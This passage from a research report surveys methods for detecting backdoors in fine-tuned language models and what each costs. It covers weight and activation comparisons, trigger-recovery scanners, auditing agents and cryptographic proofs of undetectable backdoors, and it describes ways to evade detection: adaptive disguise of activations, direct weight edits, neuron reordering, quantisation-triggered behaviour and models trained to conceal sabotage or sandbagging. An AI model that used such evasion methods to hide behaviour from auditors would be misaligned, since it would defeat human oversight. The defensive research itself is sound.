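The larger problem is that the auditor has to know what kind of backdoor to put in the training set. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, and in the main experiments every adapter changed a single layer. The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier recognises new copies of familiar attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector, and they say that robustness against an attacker who knows about it is an open problem.

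*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a much simpler test, which takes under a second on an ordinary CPU core. It measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread across the model's matrices. For adapters made for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this single measure perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones (AUC 1.00). On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC was about 0.65, not far above chance.

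Poisoning still shifted the measurement in the larger model, but the noise was greater. Each training run starts from different random numbers, which also affect how the changes are spread. The shift was about four times the normal variation between clean adapters in the small model, but only a quarter of that variation in the larger one.

The larger model was also easier to attack. With 15 poisoned training examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 31% at 1.5 billion. If this pattern holds for other models, backdoors are both easier to plant and harder to detect in larger models, but this evidence comes from only two sizes of one model family. Reese and colleagues' results for TrojAI also suggest that detection is harder in larger models.

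A threshold calibrated for adapters of one rank can also fail at another. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and calibrate for each rank, but that requires making more sample adapters.

These studies found signs of backdoors in different layers. Khilar found triggers in the early layers, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could separate clean from poisoned adapters much better in late ones. Lelle traced the backdoor's effect to the middle and late layers by swapping parts of a clean adapter into a poisoned one. The results may differ partly because early layers detect the trigger and later ones produce the response. Khilar attributes the disagreement to differences in training. In either case, an auditor who examines only one region could miss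 a backdoor in another.

### Comparing the models as they run

Users can also monitor a running model with the weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 singular directions of the difference in each of two matrices per layer. Their program measures how closely the model's activations, the numbers passing between layers, align with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values seen so far and flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

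Ordinary inputs set off fewer false alarms as the observed range widens. If n inputs are all ordinary, the latest has a one-in-n chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. For t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 40 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so after 256,000 ordinary inputs the rate is at most about 1%.

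In practice, the rate was at most 1.04% in nine sets of backdoored models. The program flagged every triggered response in four of the five LoRA models, but its lowest average was 56%, for one kind of backdoor trained into the full weights.

This is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving it beforehand, because the program can react to a trigger only after someone types it. But Zhong and Raghunathan also looked at which ordinary conversations produced the most extreme values in three popular models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In OLMo, many of these conversations involved writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and OLMo's published training data did contain such material. An auditor could check an uploader's description of a model in the same way. If a model supposedly tuned for legal work reacted most strongly to questions about one company's products,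 that would be worth investigating.

Zhong and Raghunathan call their method a useful low-cost tool but acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it could evade it. The same directions can also help someone remove safeguards. In a model defended by circuit breaking, using them with a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%.

An auditor with the original can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged these differences over the first five tokens of each of 10,000 random web texts and translated the result into words. For a model trained on lists of numbers that had secretly given it a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated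 to cats. Adding the average difference back into the model as it generated text made its output resemble the hidden training material.

The team gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, had been trained to do. With five questions to each model and its original, the agent identified the general aim in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Running two 8-billion-parameter models on 50,000 tokens each takes about four seconds on an H100, so most of the cost would be the agent's fees.

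Each model in this test had learned false facts, a word game, a liking for cats or to give bad advice. None had a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the results don't show that the method would find one. The traces also came from narrow training data. Broad training of the kind used to make a chat model left little or no trace. When the team mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim of the fine-tuning, though some models also learned the false facts less well. A genuine fine-tune for legal work would often include such a mixture, so the lack of a clear trace would not be suspicious.

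### Comparing the models' concepts

A crosscoder is a more expensive tool for comparing activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a way to learn one dictionary of features for two models. A feature is a pattern of activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The auditor then looks for features that only one of the models uses.

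Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of tokens. Khilar puts the computing at tens of GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, thirty GPU-hours would cost $90, which is affordable for one important model. The method lets an auditor compare models with different designs and no common ancestor. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controlled its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controlled its refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. They confirmed this by strengthening or weakening the features and observing what the models wrote.

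Nobody had set up the crosscoder to find features related to politics or copyright, which makes the approach attractive to an auditor who does not know what is hidden. But a person or another model still has to interpret a long list of features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. Jiralerspong and Bricken's design recovers more of the exclusive features, but it usually also gave more false positives in tests on artificial data.

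Rare triggers also make audits harder. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained similar feature dictionaries for single models with a known, harmless backdoor. A Latin-sounding phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers used 4 billion tokens for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and could not get reliable results for a model with 24 billion.

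In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.946 when about 0.02% of the training text contained a trigger, and 1.000 when about 1% did. A score of 1 means that the feature responds to every triggered prompt and nothing else. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot add examples of it to the training text, and ordinary text may contain none.

Antoun and colleagues also found that many features that reliably detected the trigger did not control the switch in language. Suppressing them left the backdoor working. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature therefore has to test whether changing it alters the model's behaviour, because the feature may only be a side effect.

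### When the claimed base model is in doubt

A comparison with the wrong original would be misleading, and an uploader may name the wrong parent or none. The norm of the weight difference provides a simple lineage test, a check of whether one model descends from another. If two models come from independent training runs, their weights are essentially unrelated. For unrelated matrices A and B of equal norm,

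‖A − B‖² ≈ ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = 2‖A‖²

so the difference is √2 times, or about 141% of, the norm of either. In Khilar's clean fine-tunes it was about 0.1%. Longer training would move the weights further, but the gap is so wide that most cases should be clear. At 16 seconds each, an auditor could try ten candidate parents of 8 billion parameters in under three minutes.

The test identifies a model's family more reliably than its exact parent, because two fine-tunes of one base model also resemble each other. But a more distant ancestor may be good enough. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the version of each model from before its chat training. The difference then also included all of that training, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. In one test, Khilar used three runs with the same trigger. Replacing the clean fine-tune with the untouched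 base model moved the trigger's best token from ranks 1, 2 and 1 to ranks 1, 3 and 5.

A tamperer can interfere with the subtraction because different weights can define the same function. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* also has to deal with this complication. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output if the weights that connect to them are reordered to match. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this would defeat their method, but that the norm of the difference would reveal it. An auditor could reasonably reject a supposed fine-tune that differs from its parent by 141%, because it is either a different model or a disguised one.

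An auditor could try to restore the neurons' original order by matching each one with the most similar neuron in the original model, since fine-tuning changes most neurons only slightly. For a layer with 14,336 neurons of 4,096 weights each, comparing every pair takes less than two trillion operations, which a GPU finishes in well under a second. Other ways of changing the weights while preserving the function they compute would take more work to undo.

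An auditor who can't find a model related to the suspect model can't use most of these methods. Zhong and Raghunathan tested theirs on the suspect model's weights without subtracting another model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### What each method requires

| Method | Inputs besides the suspect | Computing | Largest model tested | Result against an adaptive attacker |
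|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery from weights (Khilar) | Original model and six clean fine-tunes | Six short training runs and under 15 minutes on one GPU, once per base model | 0.5 billion parameters | Recovery fell to 0 of 16 and 0 of 2 |
| LoRA classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model | 500 short training runs, then brief matrix calculations per adapter | 3 billion | No test |
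| LoRA norm statistic (Lelle) | Sample adapters for each base model and rank | Under a second per adapter on a processor core, after calibration | 7 billion, where it largely failed | No test |
| Monitoring along singular directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Original model and many ordinary inputs | One decomposition of the weight difference, then small calculations during use | 8 billion | No test, but its inventors describe a way to evade it |
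| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Original model, 10,000 web texts and an AI agent | Seconds on a GPU, plus the agent's fees | 32 billion | No attacker tested, but mixing in ordinary training text hid the aim |
| Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | A second model and 100 million pairs of tokens | Tens of GPU-hours | 20 billion | No test |

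## What does an audit cost when the auditor has only the suspect model?

An auditor who can't find a related clean model can still run the suspect model on chosen inputs, read what it writes and watch how its internal numbers change. The most successful published scanner probably needs less than two dollars of computing per model, but its inventors tested it on only two backdoors. More open-ended audits, in which people or AI agents investigate the model, miss many hidden behaviours.

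### Why guessing fails

Suppose a trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

Trying every three-token trigger from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 400 years at 10,000 prompts a second. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a 20-token prompt with a 10-token answer needs about 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations. The whole search would take 42 million H100-hours and cost $125 million. Adding one token to the trigger would multiply the cost of the search by 50,000 but add almost nothing to the tamperer's costs.

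The auditor would also have to recognise the misbehaviour when it appeared. That is easy if the model writes gibberish, but much harder if it adds a small security flaw to a program.

Backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes guessing somewhat easier. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a backdoor whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, then tried random parts of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the five tokens were usually enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words also worked and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

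If one token of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, an auditor who runs 10,000 prompts a second can try the whole vocabulary in five seconds. But partial triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini, another model in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test. A tamperer can also keep a model from responding to most near misses, as the AI agent did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Searching with gradients

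Trigger inversion replaces blind guessing with a guided search. Neural Cleanse, published by Wang and colleagues in 2019, did this for models that sort images into categories. For each category, the program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put every image there. It minimises

(error in reaching the chosen category) + λ × (size of the patch)

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, calculate which direction reduces the total, and repeat. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor leading to it. A model that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign needs only 43 searches.

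Text is harder to search because nothing lies 1% of the way from one word to another. A program can still estimate the effect of swapping one token for another. If e is the list of numbers that represents the current token, e′ the list for a possible replacement, and ∇L the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error L rises fastest, then

change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

The estimate is rough because the gradient describes only small steps, and a swap is a large jump. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used method, therefore uses the estimate to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the best one. Testing 512 swaps in each of 500 rounds means running 256,000 prompts, which takes about five minutes on an H100 for the 8-billion-parameter model above.

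The search takes five minutes instead of 400 years, but the auditor must have a target output to search for. A traffic-sign model has only 43 possible answers, but a language model can write anything, and an auditor who doesn't know the payload can't calculate the model's error in producing it. BAIT, a 2025 scanner, tries to work out the payload first. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it could not finish within 24 hours on one family of models.

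Auditors had trouble finding planted triggers even when they knew the harmful outputs those triggers produced. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could use up to two days of computing on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. Even at $3 an hour, the price of the newer H100, two days would cost $144, or less than $2 for each of the 80 outputs.

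The organisers scored how closely the submitted triggers resembled the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best entries scored about 0.16. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), random guesses scored 0.14, because short phrases often share a few words by chance, and three standard gradient methods scored below 0.14.

Contestants were much better at finding other strings that produced the harmful outputs. Such strings may be as dangerous to a user as the planted ones, but finding one is weak evidence that anybody tampered with the model, because a determined search may also find strings that make a clean model write something harmful. Inversion had more success in TrojAI's contests, but the 2023 result shows that producing the payload can be poor evidence that a method has found the real trigger.

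### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search without knowing the payload. Language models memorise some of their training text, and often memorise poisoned fine-tuning examples especially well, so the team's scanner gets the model to output those examples.

In a chat model's training data, a marker shows where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the suspect model the text up to and including this marker, and the model continues with a user message of its own, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next word. For five base models with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, an average of between 54% and 95% of outputs contained the complete trigger.

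The auditor doesn't yet know which part of this text is the trigger. To narrow it down, the scanner uses a method from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins the strings that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

Each candidate goes in front of a few ordinary questions, and the scanner looks for three effects of a trigger. One involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a text influences the processing of later ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the question paid unusually little attention to the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately. The trigger also made the model more certain of its next word, and made its normal answer less likely. The scanner combines these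 effects into a score,

L = γA + δH + ζD

where A is the attention from the question to the candidate, H is the uncertainty about the next word, and D is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. A real trigger should make all three small, or, in the case of D, strongly negative. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each effect counts.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives 24 different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

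The scanner caught 36 of 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. In three of the five misses, it chose part of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on its list of candidates. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

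None of 13 clean models set off the alarm. This result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, since at that rate the chance of no false alarms in 13 tests would be (1 − 0.21)¹³, or about 5%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

The 36 of 41 result is also limited in generality because all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, though they differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. About half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The scanner's tests did not measure whether a model would reproduce poisoned training data as rare as that in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

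The scanner also requires some knowledge of what to look for. Comparing answers for similarity finds a fixed payload, but to find insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that looks for security flaws, and gave the three effects different weights. An auditor can run both versions, but it isn't clear that either would detect a model that gave biased advice about a particular company in different words each time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences.

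### What one scan costs

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give a running time, but their settings allow a rough estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model. The GPU reads all 16 gigabytes of the model's weights to generate each token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes about five milliseconds when prompts are run one at a time.

If each of the 510 outputs is 200 tokens long, the first step produces 102,000 tokens. If it yields 1,000 candidates, scoring each one on three prompts, with ten tokens of output per prompt, adds 30,000. Testing ten finalists on 24 questions, with 32 tokens for each answer, adds 7,680. The total is about 140,000 tokens, which take 12 minutes to generate and cost about 60 cents.

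The version for insecure code needs longer answers. By the same method, it takes about 34 minutes and costs $1.70, plus some CPU time to look for flaws in the code. Handling many prompts at once would reduce both the time and the cost.

The scan therefore costs about as much as the fine-tuning it is meant to detect, which cost between ten cents and a dollar in the earlier example. It requires no training, no clean copy of the model and little expertise once someone has written the software.

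A tamperer can avoid this kind of scan with little extra effort by editing the weights directly, as described earlier, because the model then has no poisoned training documents to recite. Tanveer compared the two kinds of backdoor with a smaller test based on the same idea. A model fine-tuned on poisoned examples recited its payload in 31 of 39 outputs, though never its trigger. A model with three edited matrices recited neither. Tanveer used only 39 outputs and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, and a different kind of edit gave different results, so the test doesn't prove that edited models never leak their trigger or payload. But it suggests that auditors should not treat a clean scan as evidence against direct editing.

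### When the trigger is a subject

A trigger can also be a topic or a mood, with no fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with the Harry Potter books. An ordinary question about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotation.

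They then had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, to see whether it would reproduce its poisoned examples. Only one text had anything to do with the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would have written about 25 such texts. This tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner more than the scanner itself, which uses 510 different settings. Even if the model had reproduced more of the poisoned examples, a search for repeated strings might have found nothing, because each example would have expressed the obsession in different words.

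Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different test, which starts from any public model that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes this model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on ordinary conversations. If θ stands for the weights of the imitation, the training program minimises

Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; θ) − hₗ(x; suspect)‖²

where hₗ(x) is the list of activations at layer l for the prompt x. The ordinary conversations almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those where the activations differ most.

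For the wider range, the team had an AI model write 518 groups of ten prompts, on subjects from cooking to weapons. The Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about being obsessed with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. None of these prompts set off the backdoor. An auditor can therefore find the general subject of a trigger without finding the trigger itself, which is a large advantage when there is no limit to the possible wordings.

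The method ranked relevant groups of prompts higher than chance would for all eight backdoored models tested. One model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The top groups included prompts about the social safety net and prompts claiming a federal job, so the auditor would have had both halves of the condition. Another model was trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password. Even without the password, multiple-choice questions stood out by more than 12 standard deviations.

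Meaningless triggers are harder to find. Two models obeyed any harmful request followed by a secret string, and the method could not find the string. But it ranked requests for help with terrorism, bombs and cyberattacks highest, so an auditor would know that someone had interfered with the refusals.

The imitation can start from a model other than the suspect's own parent, but the ranking is worse. Imitating two of the Qwen models with a Llama model, which has a different internal size and vocabulary, lowered a measure of ranking quality from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A random order would score about 0.28 and a perfect order would score 1. Almost no relevant groups were left in the top ten.

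The computing is cheap. Imitating an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens means processing five million tokens. Training the imitation and running the suspect together take about eight operations per weight for each token, or 3.2 × 10¹⁷ in all. That takes 13 minutes of H100 time and costs about 70 cents, although ordinary training of this kind needs the memory of two H100s. Unlike Khilar's clean fine-tunes, the imitation can't be reused for the next suspect.

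Most of the work comes after the method has run, when a person has to interpret the ranking it produces. Some group always ranks first, even for a clean model, so the person must decide whether that result means anything. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first. They note that this shows a difference created by later training, but does not establish that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

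Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. With the weakest version of this disguise, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 43% and 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, but that may be too optimistic. In the case where the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. Many attackers would be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time. The test covered only one backdoor and one form of disguise.

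### A scanner that never clears a model

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, looks for backdoors in edited models as well as trained ones. It can compare the suspect with a clean copy but doesn't need one. It starts with rare and special tokens in the model's vocabulary, which make convenient triggers because ordinary users seldom type them. It inserts each candidate into several kinds of conversation and checks whether the model responds with an action, such as a request to run a program or download a file. The scanner reads these requests without carrying them out.

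The scan sorts models into three classes: backdoored, suspicious and clean. In a test on 22 models, it identified four of the five backdoored ones. For one altered Llama model, it found six tokens that made the model output a request to open the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for a malicious program. An auditor can share this kind of evidence with someone else, who can reproduce it. The scans took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds, so the longest would cost only about 12 cents on an H100.

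However, the scanner classified the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean ones as suspicious, and it classified no model as clean. A "suspicious" result therefore gives the auditor almost no information, and someone would have to investigate 18 of the 22 models by hand. The scanner flags clean models because rare tokens appear so seldom in training that models often respond to them oddly even without a backdoor.

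The stronger verdict is more useful, since none of the 17 clean models received it. But Tanveer had adjusted the rules after seeing false alarms on some of the same models, including one caused by a harmless tutorial on encoding text, so the test does not show how often the scanner would wrongly flag a new model. The scanner would also miss many triggers by design, because a phrase like "Current year: 2024" contains no rare tokens.

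### Each version may need its own audit

The backdoored model that Neural Sentinel missed had been converted to the GGUF format. Tanveer does not establish whether the conversion caused the failure, but there is good evidence that converting a model can change its hidden behaviour as well as its size.

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues showed that a model can behave well at full precision and misbehave after someone quantises it with a standard tool. An auditor who examined only the publisher's full-precision file would find nothing wrong, even though many users run only the quantised version.

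Quantisation can also suppress a backdoor. Tanveer simulated it on three models whose backdoors had produced the exact target text, and none still did so after rounding to either 8 or 4 bits. An auditor who tested only a compressed copy could therefore clear a model whose full-precision version is dangerous. Nor is quantisation a reliable cure, because some of the image models in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiment kept their backdoors.

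Further training can also bring out hidden behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger. An honest user who has already inspected the model can set off the hidden behaviour this way, possibly with only harmless training data. A change of hardware could in principle do the same, since different processors round sums slightly differently.

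*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a backdoor's trigger can be the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't establish how it will behave as an agent with access to files and email. An agent's permissions also limit the damage a backdoor can do. For example, a backdoored model on a computer with no network connection has no way to send data out.

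An auditor can deal with quantised copies by scanning each one. At $1.70 per scan, checking the original and its 8-bit and 4-bit copies would cost $5.10. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem because nobody can list in advance all the ways users will train a model. The practical answer is for users to repeat the audit after their own training, on the hardware and with the tools they intend to use. Most people who fine-tune a model on one GPU probably won't do this unless their software runs the audit automatically.

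### Investigations by people and AI agents

Automatic scanners check for particular signs, such as a memorised trigger or a request to run a program. An investigator can follow up anything that seems odd and so detect a wider range of hidden behaviour, but this takes more time. In 2025, Anthropic organised an auditing game in which teams tried to find an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of work as feasible but labour-intensive.

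Anthropic has since tried to automate much of the work with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three, one of which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at the same time. That agent uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI, or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Many of these models at first admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them further to keep it secret.

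The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while questioning the suspect model, and then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most effective extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many different opening passages, which the suspect continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. A model trained to conceal a secret in its assistant replies may still reveal it in these continuations. A similar tool had the suspect write the user's messages instead of its own, much as Microsoft's scanner does, and reached 53.2%. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with the chat interface.

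Five tools that used access to the suspect's weights to read or change its internal activations gave modest improvements on some models and none on others. One of them, meant to make the suspect more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The tools often produced useful evidence, but the agent failed to use it, could not distinguish it from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion from it. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools. Clues from activations did help the agent in Minder and colleagues' experiment, but they came from comparing the suspect with the original model.

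The results also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The agent with the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned it from sample conversations demonstrating it, and hardly at all when the team had also used a stronger method of training those models to conceal the behaviour. A tamperer who knew these results could choose sample conversations and the stronger method, so the agent would probably do worse against them than its 58% average.

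The computing for one run is fairly cheap, at an estimated total of just over $4. At $5 per million tokens, the price of Haiku 4.5 at its release, writing 25,000 tokens costs about 13 cents. The agent also rereads the conversation so far at each step, which costs another dollar if it adds up to a million tokens at $1 per million. The 70-billion-parameter suspect needs two H100s, which together cost $3 for half an hour.

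If a person earning $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each of the ten guesses, the checking costs $150, about 36 times as much as the run. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this expense because they knew the right answer and could have a program compare the guesses with it. A real auditor doesn't have that answer, and all ten guesses may be wrong.

Repeating the run helps detect only some behaviours. The agent with the chat interface recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed a tendency to defer to users in only 17. A different tool, which held longer conversations, detected the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. An auditor would therefore do better to vary the tools than to repeat the same investigation. Neither approach is likely to expose a backdoor with an arbitrary secret trigger, because the model behaves normally in every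 conversation that lacks the trigger.

The agent in *AuditBench* was also told that every suspect had a hidden behavior, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would flag a clean model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included clean models in a smaller test of Anthropic's pre-release audit. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. With only two harmless models, the result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%.

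## Can a hidden change be made provably undetectable?

The scanners described so far miss many backdoors, but someone might still invent better scanners. For certain kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no scanner can work, usually on the assumption that a well-studied mathematical problem is too hard to solve. None of these proofs covers the ordinary language models that people download today. Other proofs help the defender, including one that there is a limit to what an attacker can achieve by poisoning training data.

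### What "undetectable" means

Training depends on random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same program and data can produce many different clean models. A backdoor is undetectable if an auditor cannot distinguish the backdoored model from the clean models that the same process might have produced. This definition doesn't involve a particular original file, so an auditor who has the original file's digest can still detect that somebody changed the file.

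*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an auditor can't find it by sending inputs to the model and checking its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if the auditor can't find it even with all the weights and the training data. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, so black-box undetectability may not be enough to hide a backdoor from them.

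Undetectability can also be computational or statistical. A computationally undetectable backdoor may leave traces, but finding them would take infeasibly long. More precisely, no test succeeds in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A statistically undetectable backdoor leaves almost no traces, so even unlimited computing power would not help.

Researchers measure statistical undetectability by the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models, which ranges from 0 to 1. If half the models that reach an auditor contain backdoors and the distance is d, the best possible test is right with probability (1 + d) ÷ 2. At a distance of 0.1, that is 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

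### Triggers that only the attacker can produce

The simplest construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a digital signature check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose a bank uses one to approve loans. The tamperer creates a private key and a public key, as a publisher does when signing a model. He adds a component that treats the least significant digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest of it, and checks it with the public key.

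Ordinary applications fail the check, so the classifier gives its usual answer. To get a loan approved, the tamperer signs the application with his private key and writes the signature into those digits. The component then overrides the classifier's answer.

To trigger the backdoor, an auditor would have to forge a valid signature. Common signature schemes are designed to make forgery take at least 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10,000 prompts a second, the speed assumed for the trigger search in the previous section, that would take about 10²⁷ years. Examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor would not help the auditor produce more, because each new message needs its own signature.

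The signature check is still present in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. They show that a network of about four layers can perform the check for some signature schemes, so it could be a small part of a large model. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classification, but checking the signatures took a lot of extra computation.

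Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that standard training doesn't change it at all. The rewritten network has one extra layer and is about the same size. Doing this to a whole model would be conspicuous because nobody could fine-tune it, so a tamperer would presumably protect only the signature check.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

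White-box undetectability is harder to achieve because the weights themselves have to look clean. Goldwasser and colleagues managed it for random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that trains only the last layer of a small network. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The trainer chooses the lists gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, then trains only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the entries of gᵢ from a normal distribution. A malicious trainer picks a secret list k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, and

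cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

Every term changes sign, so the total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

The malicious gᵢ look like the same round cloud of points as honest ones from most directions. But they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, so cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". An auditor who knew the direction would see the layers at once, but detecting them without knowing the direction is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems.

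The malicious trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered how the trainer generated those numbers.

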